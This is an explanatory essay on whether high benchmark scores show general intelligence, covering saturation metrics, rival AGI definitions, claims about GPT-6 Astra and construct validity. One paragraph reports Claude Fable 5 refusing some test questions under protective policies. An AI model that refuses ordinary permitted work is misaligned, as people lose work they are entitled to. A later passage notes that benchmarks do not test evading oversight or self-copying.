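# Does Benchmark Saturation Show General Intelligence? Tool AI, Oracle AI and General AI

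## Benchmarks, saturation and the inference to general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine's competence across a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The leading systems now reach top scores on many benchmarks soon after the tests appear, and some observers conclude that general intelligence has arrived. Others reply that high scores, even on many tests, do not settle the question. The disagreement is partly about measurement and partly about what "general intelligence" should mean.

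### How a benchmark produces a score

Most of the well-known benchmarks for language models (systems that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply) look like exams. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), one of the hardest, has 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, collected from nearly 1,000 specialists. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice. The rest need a short exact answer, such as how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Testers give the model each question with a standard instruction to reason and then state a final answer. A second language model compares that answer with the key, allowing for equivalent forms such as a fraction in place of a decimal. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

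The ceiling of a benchmark is the highest score a system could get. In principle that is 100%, but mistakes in the answer key can lower it by an amount that is unknown until someone rechecks the key. A human baseline is the score people get on the same tasks, and it depends heavily on who those people are. Mitchell (2021) notes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that the people tested for several widely cited language tests were typically workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. A held-out test is a set of tasks that the makers keep private so that developers cannot train a system on them, by accident or on purpose. Phan and colleagues published their 2,500 questions and kept others private to check whether models had merely been fitted to the public ones.

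Seemingly minor scoring decisions can change a benchmark result considerably. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions under the company's protective policies, and in some tests another Anthropic model answered in its place. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top where testers accepted the substitute answers, but significantly lower where they counted refusals as failures.

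### What saturation means

People have used "saturation" loosely. Stanford HAI, a university institute that tracks AI progress, applied it to benchmarks on which the best yearly result had almost stopped rising. On the image-recognition test ImageNet, for example, the top accuracy was 91% in 2021 and improved by 0.1 percentage points in 2022. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, under which a benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are near its ceiling and so close together that the differences could be noise.

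Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark stagnant, rather than saturated, when the leading models have similar scores well below the maximum. The distinction matters because a stagnant benchmark can become useful again when a new kind of model scores well above the rest. In a slide summary of the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles, as an example.

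The definition of saturation does not depend on human performance. If two models both beat the human baseline but still differ measurably from each other, the benchmark is still useful for comparing them. As an extreme example, the research group Epoch AI has built a test from open mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve but whose solutions a computer can check.

How close is "so close that the differences could be noise"? A score is an average over a limited number of questions, and another draw of questions would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures the size of that wobble. For a score s (as a fraction) on n questions, the textbook formula is √(s(1 − s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues put the square root of n in place of n, so that a few enormous test sets do not dominate the comparison. They then take the scores of the first and fifth models,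 s₁ and s₅, and compute:

- the standard error of the gap: SE = √( s₁(1 − s₁)/√n + s₅(1 − s₅)/√n )
- the gap in units of that error: R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE
- the saturation index: S = exp(−R²)

The index runs from 0 to 1 and approaches 1 as the leading models become indistinguishable. Saturation is labelled "high" from 0.7 and "very high" from 0.9.

On MATH-500, for example, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the best model in the study's data scored 99.2% and the fifth-best scored 98.2%, a gap of 0.010. The square root of 500 is about 22.4, so the two terms under the root in the standard error formula are 0.992 × 0.008/22.4 ≈ 0.00035 and 0.982 × 0.018/22.4 ≈ 0.00079. These give a standard error of about 0.034. R is therefore 0.010/0.034, or roughly 0.30, and the index is exp(−0.09), or 0.92. MATH-500 is saturated because the top models' scores are close together and near 100%.

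Using the plain 500 in the formula instead of its square root shrinks the standard error to about 0.007, raises R to 1.4 and lowers the index to 0.14, which the study would label "low". The label would change, but the models would still be judged indistinguishable, because the one-point gap would still miss the usual 95% threshold for a real difference (R above 1.96). Akhtar and colleagues' ranking of benchmarks by saturation deserves more trust than their counts of benchmarks under each label. When they made this same change across all their benchmarks, the ranking hardly moved (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks kept their label.

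The index also measures only how closely scores bunch together. The study uses the best score any model has reached so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose makers refresh its questions regularly, therefore gets an index of 0.99 although its leading models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe that case as stagnation.

### How common saturation is

Akhtar and colleagues studied why benchmarks saturate. They reviewed 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, added heavily cited benchmark papers, and searched for further tests to fill gaps. They selected 60 text-only benchmarks. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties related to saturation, including a benchmark's age, size and languages, who wrote the questions, and whether the answers are public.

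Nearly half of the benchmarks, 29 of 60, had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were in the very high group. The share rose from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those over five. That trend alone is not statistically significant. But in a regression that considered the properties together, age and the number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Part of the effect of size is arithmetic, because more questions reduce the standard error and so lower the index for the same gap. The effect of age is consistent with developers optimising against a fixed target until their models converge, but the study's data cannot establish that this is the cause.

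Expert-written benchmarks resisted saturation better than others of comparable age, but crowdsourced benchmarks tend to be older, so the effects of age and authorship are hard to separate. Keeping the test data private made no detectable difference. This is the study's most surprising result but also one of its least supported. Only four of the 60 benchmarks had private data, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected. The finding that open-ended benchmarks saturate about as fast as multiple-choice ones is better supported, because it compares 31 benchmarks with 28.

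Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen quickly. Phan and colleagues built it because leading models had already passed 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. In early 2025 the best score on the full set of questions was 8.0%, by OpenAI's o1. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

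The starting score was artificially low because the organisers rejected questions that leading models could answer. Contributors had to try each question on several of these models before submitting it. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 produced a question that the models could not answer and that went on to human review. Tool use also complicates the comparison. An unofficial web copy of Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists *Humanity's Last Exam* scores of 56.8% from reasoning alone and 64.7% with web search and the ability to run code. If tools add about eight points, they explain little of a 66-point rise.

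This does not make Humanity's Last Exam saturated in the strict sense. In the data that Akhtar and colleagues used, the first model led the fifth by 11.4 points, which gives a saturation index of only 0.22. A best score of 74.2% may also still be well below the ceiling. Even so, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, which publishes *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the exam as a "legacy" evaluation, alongside MATH-500, and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index.

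### From the ceiling to general intelligence

People who take such results as a sign of general intelligence rely, usually without spelling it out, on an argument of this form:

1. The system scores at the ceiling of the tests.
2. The tests sample the abilities that make up general intelligence.
3. So the system has general intelligence.

There are good reasons to take the inference from benchmark success to general intelligence seriously. Schools and employers routinely reason this way about people, often rightly. Akhtar and colleagues, who are wary of reading much into leaderboards, accept that if a benchmark was valid, saturation means that the task "can be considered 'solved'". Anyone who rejects the conclusion after every new success should also explain what would count as evidence for it. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*,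 Deni Ellis Béchard reports a friend's version of this complaint, which is that most people in 1995 would have called the intelligence of today's systems humanlike, or more than that.

One objection to Premise 1 is that a ceiling score can hide unreliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when credit required consistent success over repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. Whether a system is "at the ceiling" therefore depends on whether the scoring rule allows occasional failures. The objection seems real but limited, because the best of the five still scored 92.4% under the stricter rule, and 73% of the wrong answers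 across all 18 models involved visual perception, so the weakness is concentrated there.

Most of the serious objections are to premise 2. One is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data. A question the model has already seen no longer samples the ability it was written to sample. Mitchell adds that models can learn shortcuts, which are statistical regularities in a test that lead to the right answer without the skill in question, and that benchmark names overstate what the tests measure. A high score on the "General Language Understanding Evaluation" can lead to headlines about machines that understand language, whatever the items require. Another objection is that benchmarks cover too narrow a range of abilities. Phan and colleagues wrote that high accuracy on their own exam "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities"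 or AGI, because the exam consists of structured academic problems with known answers. Disputes over the definition of general intelligence also bear on premise 2, since the definition determines which abilities the tests have to sample.

A critic can also accept both premises without accepting that the conclusion follows. People who do well on a broad exam can usually handle tasks that were not on it, because human abilities tend to be correlated. If a model's abilities are less correlated, its performance on a fair sample of them is a much weaker basis for predicting the rest.

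### Chess and the first-step fallacy

The argument has failed before, with chess. Many people once thought chess drew on the core of human intellect, and Scientific American describes the game as a former proxy for "thinking". In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the grandmaster Garry Kasparov, and chess promptly lost its importance in discussions of intelligence. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter sees this as part of a defensive pattern in which people dismiss an ability as mechanical as soon as a machine has it. A more charitable reading is that Deep Blue refuted premise 2 for chess by showing that a machine could play at the highest level and do nothing else, which nobody could have known for certain beforehand.

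Deep Blue's admirers also made a more modest claim, quoted by Mitchell, that the machine was "the first step of an AI revolution". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called this kind of reasoning the first-step fallacy. The fallacy is to assume that narrow successes and general intelligence lie on one continuum, so that any improvement counts as progress towards general intelligence. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Mitchell found the same assumption in descriptions of IBM's Watson system and OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3.

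The precedent has less force against current models than it had against Deep Blue, which passed only one test. Anthropic credits a single underlying model with solving two open problems in the physics of black holes, formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and designing three working electronic devices. A sceptic can no longer object that the machine does only one thing. But the chess episode still shows that a task's difficulty for people is poor evidence that it requires general intelligence, so premise 2 needs its own argument.

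One such argument concerns the role a test gives the system. A tool AI computes and displays results for a person to use, but does not act on them. An oracle AI only answers questions, though it may do so on any subject and better than any human. An agent chooses and carries out actions over many steps to pursue a goal. Humanity's Last Exam tests every system as an oracle, even those that can also work as agents, and its score measures only how well they answer.

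## Rival definitions of general intelligence and what each asks of a test

Defining general intelligence as "competence across a very wide range of tasks" does not specify which tasks count, how well a system must do them, or whether it matters how the system acquired its skill. Researchers and companies have answered these questions differently. Under some of their definitions, a saturated suite of tests is fairly good evidence of general intelligence, and under others it is almost none.

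### Reward in every computable environment

The best-known mathematical definition comes from the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who published it in 2007. They had boiled down some 70 existing definitions of intelligence to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a phrase that Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, quote. Legg and Hutter's formula turns the phrase into a number:

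Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, meaning a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. A maze is one example, and chess against a fixed opponent is another.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. It is infinite.
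- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the sum. It halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count most.

The weights add up to no more than 1, which keeps the score between 0 and 1.

A test suite determines only the terms of the sum for the environments it contains. Suppose a suite has 1,000 environments and each needs a 20-bit program. Each then has a weight of 2^(−20), about one in a million, so a perfect score contributes only about 0.001. Two agents with perfect scores could still differ by whatever the untested environments add. Realistic tests contribute even less. A program that simulates a web browser, or stores the questions and answers of a long exam, takes many thousands of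 bits, so its weight is practically zero.

A finite suite could do much better in principle, because the weights have a finite total and some finite set of simple environments accounts for nearly all of it. But no algorithm can compute K for every environment, so nobody can work out how much of the total a given suite covers. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure length. If a change of language adds 10 bits to an environment's shortest program, the environment's weight falls by a factor of 1,024.

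Hernández-Orallo and Dowe designed a more practical test in the same spirit, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test, which appears in a survey of proposed tests in the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It generates interactive environments by a procedure instead of taking them from a fixed list. This gives less certainty about performance in particular environments but allows an estimate of the average across them, which seems more useful if the aim is to learn about environments nobody has tried.

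### Skill relative to what it cost to learn

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong thing to measure. With enough training data or hand-written rules, a developer can buy skill at almost any well-defined task, and the score then reflects the purchase. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. In simplified form:

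I = average over tasks T of [ w × GD / (P + E) ]

Here w is the value placed on reaching a given level of skill at the task. GD is the generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the training material did not supply. P is the system's priors, the relevant knowledge it has before it learns anything, and E is the relevant information it takes from experience. Chollet measured these quantities by program length, much as Legg and Hutter measured complexity. The full formula averages over the possible sequences of training material.

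Suppose two systems reach the same level of skill at a task with weight w = 1, generalization difficulty GD = 0.5 and priors P = 0.1. The first needed little experience (E = 0.15), so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.15) = 2. The second needed a lot (E = 0.9), so it scores 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5. The two would tie on a benchmark, but under Chollet's formula the first is four times as intelligent on this task.

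Training data can also reduce the numerator. If the data contains the solution, GD falls to zero and success adds nothing to the measure of intelligence, however high the score. Under this definition, contamination is the extreme case of a reduction that occurs whenever developers train heavily on tasks like those in the test.

A saturated suite therefore supplies only one of the inputs, whether the system reached the required skill. The tester also needs to know what the system learned from, and developers of leading models seldom publish their training data in full. The practical solution is to set tasks that are new to everyone, and Chollet built the ARC-AGI puzzles for that purpose.

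Some researchers reject claims of AGI on similar grounds. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* quotes Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term AGI, as saying that a truly intelligent system would have "read far less than us" and would still learn and reason better. One objection is that this comparison is unfair to models, because human brains are the product of a long evolution and a model's training on internet text stands in for that inheritance. The objection partly answers Bach but is weaker against Chollet's formula, which adds priors (P) and experience (E) together. Calling the training "evolution" moves a quantity from E to P without changing the sum. Counting inherited knowledge would also lower the human score, by an unknown amount.

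A system that had already learned every task anyone wanted done could score poorly on Chollet's measure if it had learned them very inefficiently, and few of its users would care. The measure is much more informative about how a system will cope with tasks its developers did not anticipate than about what it can do today.

### Profiles of abilities

Other researchers still measure skill but require it to be broad. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rated breadth and performance separately. Their performance levels are "emerging" (roughly equal to an unskilled person), "competent" (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). Each level has a narrow and a general version, so a chess engine is superhuman but narrow. Competent AGI would have to match the median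 skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 one level lower, as emerging AGI.

On this scheme a system can be general without being very good, and the best argument that AGI is already here relies on this. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that "We got AGI when we started to have language". He argues that early language models were general though weak, unlike pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow. A model trained only to predict the next word had to learn grammar and much about the world, and could then do things nobody had trained it to do. He and Peter Norvig made this case in a 2023 essay, and Agüera y Arcas calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it can go on to master everything else.

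Musser objects that people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics, play chess and compose music, so in humans language is a separate faculty. Agüera y Arcas answers that language models have no such clean separation. That seems a fair answer to the evidence from human brains. But a model that can be given an open-ended range of requests may not succeed at an open-ended range of them, and only testing can establish whether it does.

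Scores at the ceiling could place a system at a level on Morris and colleagues' scale if skilled adults had taken the same tests and the tests sampled most cognitive tasks. Few test suites have been given to skilled adults, and Morris and colleagues did not supply a definitive list of cognitive tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. To make this testable, the paper uses Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of data on which test scores rise and fall together. The paper's framework has ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% counts as AGI.

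| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

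Both models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to current systems, but it still shows how uneven a model's abilities can be. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. The framework tests that ability with requests such as recalling a grocery list or summarising the novel draft a user shared the day before. Neither model got any of the four points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

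The total is a sum, and a sum can hide a hole. Take a system that scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth:

- arithmetic mean: (9 × 1 + 0)/10 = 0.9, or 90%
- geometric mean: (1⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but warn that a system with a 90% total and no memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and they advise publishing the whole profile beside the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and argues that strength in one ability should not make up for a severe lack of another. When Fourati recalculated GPT-5's result with a geometric mean, it fell from 58% (a point above the original total) to 16%.

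The 16% means little, however. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with an arbitrary tiny positive number, which largely determines the score. A number a thousand times larger would have doubled it. Geometric means generally behave oddly near zero. In the example above, raising the tenth ability from 0% to 1% lifts the geometric mean from 0 to 63%. Fourati's preferred measure averages the results from a family of means, some stricter than the geometric mean, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. Fourati supports this measure by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, but two percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

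The choice of mean depends on how far one ability can stand in for another, which is a factual question. Developers already make up for missing memory storage by giving a model very long inputs, such as an entire codebase, and for unreliable recall by letting it search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they create an illusion of generality, because long inputs are expensive and fail on work that needs weeks of accumulated context. Agüera y Arcas, however, regards a model's use of outside modules as part of its generality. If notes and search let a system do the same work as a person with a good memory, the missing ability hardly matters to anyone who defines intelligence by performance. Tests on work that needs weeks of context could show whether they do.

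The framework from Hendrycks and colleagues also addresses saturation more directly than the other definitions do. It describes tasks and uses datasets as illustrations. The researchers usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for solving the task it illustrates. They recommend rephrasing questions to catch memorised answers and switching to better tests as these appear. A system that saturates a dataset can therefore get provisional credit for a narrow ability and lose it on a better test. Full marks also require more than the definition suggests. The researchers concede that a score of 100% describes someone who has mastered all the abilities tested, which many well-educated adults would not have done.

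### Most economically valuable work

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which Franzen (2026) quotes in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. This definition is attractive because it concerns consequences. Governments and workers have more reason to care whether machines can do most paid work than whether the machines have a particular profile of mental abilities.

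The charter's definition is hard to apply because it doesn't specify how to measure "most". Suppose a system outperforms people at work that takes up 60% of all working hours but earns 40% of all wages. It would meet the definition only if work is measured by hours rather than wages. The charter also doesn't specify a base year. When machines take over a task, its price tends to fall, and so does its share of economic value. Without a fixed base year, a system could keep taking over work without ever reaching "most" of what is valuable at the time.

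Definitions also differ on whether physical work counts. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, people first used "AGI" for a machine that could do any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car. As robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed the term to tasks a person could do at a computer, and later to most of the economically valuable tasks in that group. The charter's wording contains no such restriction, so, read literally, it includes nursing and bricklaying.

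A suite of tests could show that a system meets the charter's definition only if its tasks represented paid work in realistic proportions, experienced workers had done the same tasks, and the system had finished them without a person repairing the output. Exams such as Humanity's Last Exam meet none of these conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered a threshold for general intelligence of $100 billion in profit. They object that narrow products can earn billions too, and give the iPhone as their example. This is a sound objection to a profit threshold, but not to the charter's definition, which an iPhone would not meet.

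### Breadth and reliability in place of "intelligence"

In November 2025 Dhar and colleagues proposed that evaluators stop asking how intelligent a model is. Such evaluation, they argue, rests on three assumptions that people rarely separate. "Generality" is the assumption that a system should do well on many tasks, "stability" that a fixed set of tasks can stand for all of them, and "realism" that one underlying property, intelligence, explains success. They keep the first and drop the others. Their basic measure is a model's expected performance over a distribution of tasks:

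E_G(M) = the average of f_M(t), for tasks t drawn from Q

Here f_M(t) is model M's performance on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q gives the probability of meeting each task. The sum has the same structure as Legg and Hutter's, but Dhar and colleagues let the evaluator choose Q, whereas Legg and Hutter fixed the weights mathematically. That makes the measure usable, but people who disagree about what counts as general will also disagree about which Q to choose.

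Their case against "intelligence" benchmarks rests partly on the finding that models that rank high on ARC-AGI do not always rank high on LMArena, a site where users vote on which of two answers they prefer. This is weak evidence, because the votes measure what people like, and a mismatch could just as well count against LMArena.

They add that an average is not enough. Two models with the same average could fail in very different places, one only on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones. They therefore plot a model's success rate ψ(h) against difficulty h and measure how widely the successes spread:

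S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh, with generality Γ = 1/S

where h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks the model succeeds at. The idea is sensible, because users can plan around a model that succeeds reliably up to a certain difficulty and then fails. The formula does not quite capture it. Compare a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond with a model that solves everything up to difficulty 4. The second can do all that the first can and more, but its successes are more spread out, so S is about 2.3 against 0.29, and its "generality" comes out eight times lower. Γ makes sense only alongside a separate measure of how difficult the tasks are that a model can solve.

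This definition is the best suited to testing. Dhar and colleagues extend a standard result from learning theory to show that testing a model on n tasks instead of one shrinks the margin of error on its average performance by a factor of about √n, so a suite of 100 tasks makes the margin roughly ten times smaller. The guarantee also covers unseen tasks, but it holds only if the test tasks are drawn at random from Q. Benchmark designers instead choose questions that are easy to grade or, as with Humanity's Last Exam, questions that current models get wrong. A model that saturated a suite of randomly drawn tasks would come close to satisfying this definition for as long as Q stayed the same.

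### GPT-6 Astra and the claims of September 2026

OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", but his other remarks were more guarded. According to a report from the briefing relayed in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once had under an agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) also reported that OpenAI was not officially calling the model AGI and that Brockman was giving a personal view.

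Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared more bluntly that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, so Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. It was also his second such declaration of the year, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The first time, he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents, and if he was right then, AGI arrived before Astra did.

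The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, examined both statements a week after the launch. It found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and said that no generally accepted test exists. It then compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. On agent tests, it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where a system operates a desktop computer, 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 41.4% on AutomationBench. For some of the proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game, the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models.

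Legg and Hutter, Chollet, and Dhar and colleagues all define general intelligence as a matter of degree and set no cut-off, so nobody can yet use their definitions to check the claim that "AGI has arrived". Their measures could at most show that Astra ranks above other systems. Nobody can compute Astra's score on Legg and Hutter's formula. For Chollet's measure, the most relevant evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles on which Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness (the software around the model). Dhar and colleagues' measure would probably count against Astra, because it has near-perfect results on research mathematics but fails on more than half of AutomationBench. This is the scattered pattern they warn about, at least if difficulty means difficulty for people.

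The other definitions do have thresholds. The claim is easiest to defend on Morris and colleagues' scheme, where AI systems had already reached the lowest general level in 2023. But then Astra did not bring AGI, and the question becomes whether it reached the competent level, which requires comparing it with skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. On Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, Astra would need full marks for all ten abilities, including memory storage, on which GPT-5 scored zero. A high score on Humanity's Last Exam has almost no bearing on whether Astra would get them.

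OpenAI's charter is the natural standard for a claim by OpenAI's president, and Franzen presented the charter's definition alongside the launch announcement. The agent tests are the most relevant to that definition. Scores between 41% and 73% do not look like outperforming people at most work, although we cannot be sure without human results on the same tasks. Ben Goertzel, another early advocate of AGI, told Musser that Astra only did things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. He meant this as a reason not to call it AGI, but for an employer, the same work done faster is better performance, so his observation partly supports the claim under the charter's definition.

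It can also be unclear which system the evidence is about. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof addressing the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra only formalised and verified it. Several systems with different abilities are not one general system unless something combines them.

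The psychologist Gary Marcus answered Huang with a standard he had helped write before Astra existed. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had listed ten very different tasks and agreed that a system able to do at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Under this standard a claim of AGI can turn out to be false, though one can dispute the choice of tasks or the pass mark of eight.

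## What a high score on one benchmark measures

A standard such as Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks works only if passing a task is evidence of the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists call this property construct validity. A construct is a quality that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or reasoning, so a test designer has to argue that right answers are evidence of it. The argument can fail badly. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a check of popular tests for AI agents in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline-booking tasks.

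### Four kinds of evidence

Content evidence concerns whether the items cover the whole construct or only the part that is easy to test. Caban cites an analysis that sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the model capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. The tendency to hallucinate accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage and reliability for 31.2%. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, so regulators could learn nothing about those abilities even from top scores on every one of these benchmarks.

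Criterion evidence comes from comparing scores with an outcome outside the test. Jung and colleagues gave language models the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure attitudes such as sexism and racism in people, then observed how the models behaved in matched tasks. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) reports that the models' ranking by questionnaire did not match their ranking by behaviour. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

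The same questionnaires showed good convergent evidence, which is agreement between tests of the same or related things. Models that scored high on sexism also tended to score high on racism (a rank correlation of 0.47), as psychological theory predicts. Agreement among tests therefore doesn't guarantee that any of them predicts behaviour.

The reverse check, discriminant evidence, is whether tests of different things give different results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical BBQ item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings on BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with rankings on reasoning tests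 than with rankings on other bias tests, by 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). This matters because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new model. The comparison is a little unfair to BBQ, though, because the other bias tests often give different results from one another.

Desai and colleagues also found that the answer format affects the score. In a regression across pairs of benchmarks, sharing a format (multiple choice, exact short answer, or free text marked by another model) had about twice the weight of sharing a subject in predicting whether two benchmarks would rank models similarly.

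### Can a finite test stand for general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made a more basic objection, about content, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They argue that no dataset can represent general ability, because general ability is unbounded and every dataset is a finite collection that particular people assembled from particular material. They compare benchmarks that people treat as measures of general ability to the museum of everything in the Sesame Street book that the paper's title comes from. In the book, the Muppet Grover walks through "The Carrot Room" and "The Tall Hall", then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

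Raji and colleagues' two main cases are GLUE, the language-understanding test, and ImageNet. GLUE's designers gathered 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues and narrowed them down largely for practical reasons, such as licensing and awkward file formats. ImageNet's designers took their categories from twelve branches of an existing word database, including fish, fruit and furniture. About 45% of the images came from the United States and roughly 1% each from China and India. Raji and colleagues set artificial general intelligence aside and objected only to claims of general skill within vision or language. If they are right, the case against treating a benchmark as a test of general intelligence is even stronger.

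A limited number of tasks can still show how a system would perform on a much larger set. Pollsters learn about millions of voters by surveying a thousand, and Dhar and colleagues' guarantee for randomly drawn tasks applies the same idea to AI. But pollsters sample from a known population by a rule, while GLUE's designers had no defined population of tasks and chose from those available.

Raji and colleagues partly accept this distinction. They would expect the tasks in a legitimate test of general abilities to be "chosen systematically", or with reference to theories of those abilities, and they recommend test suites that deliberately map out a space of item types. But they deny that enlarging a "general" benchmark can repair it, and write that the remedy for Grover's museum "is not to add more rooms".

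The argument therefore rules out unprincipled sampling and treating any sample as representative of tasks that nobody has specified, but not sampling in general. A random draw from all the support requests a company received last year would be good evidence about the rest of them. General intelligence is harder to sample because its definition includes unfamiliar tasks, and nobody has a list of those to draw from. Hendrycks and colleagues try to supply a list from theory with their ten abilities, but then someone has to show that a theory of human abilities also fits machines.

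### How often benchmark makers supply the evidence

Most language-model benchmarks lack a widely agreed definition of what they measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 of these benchmarks, selected from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Only about 41% of the benchmarks (0.782 × 0.522) therefore had a widely agreed definition.

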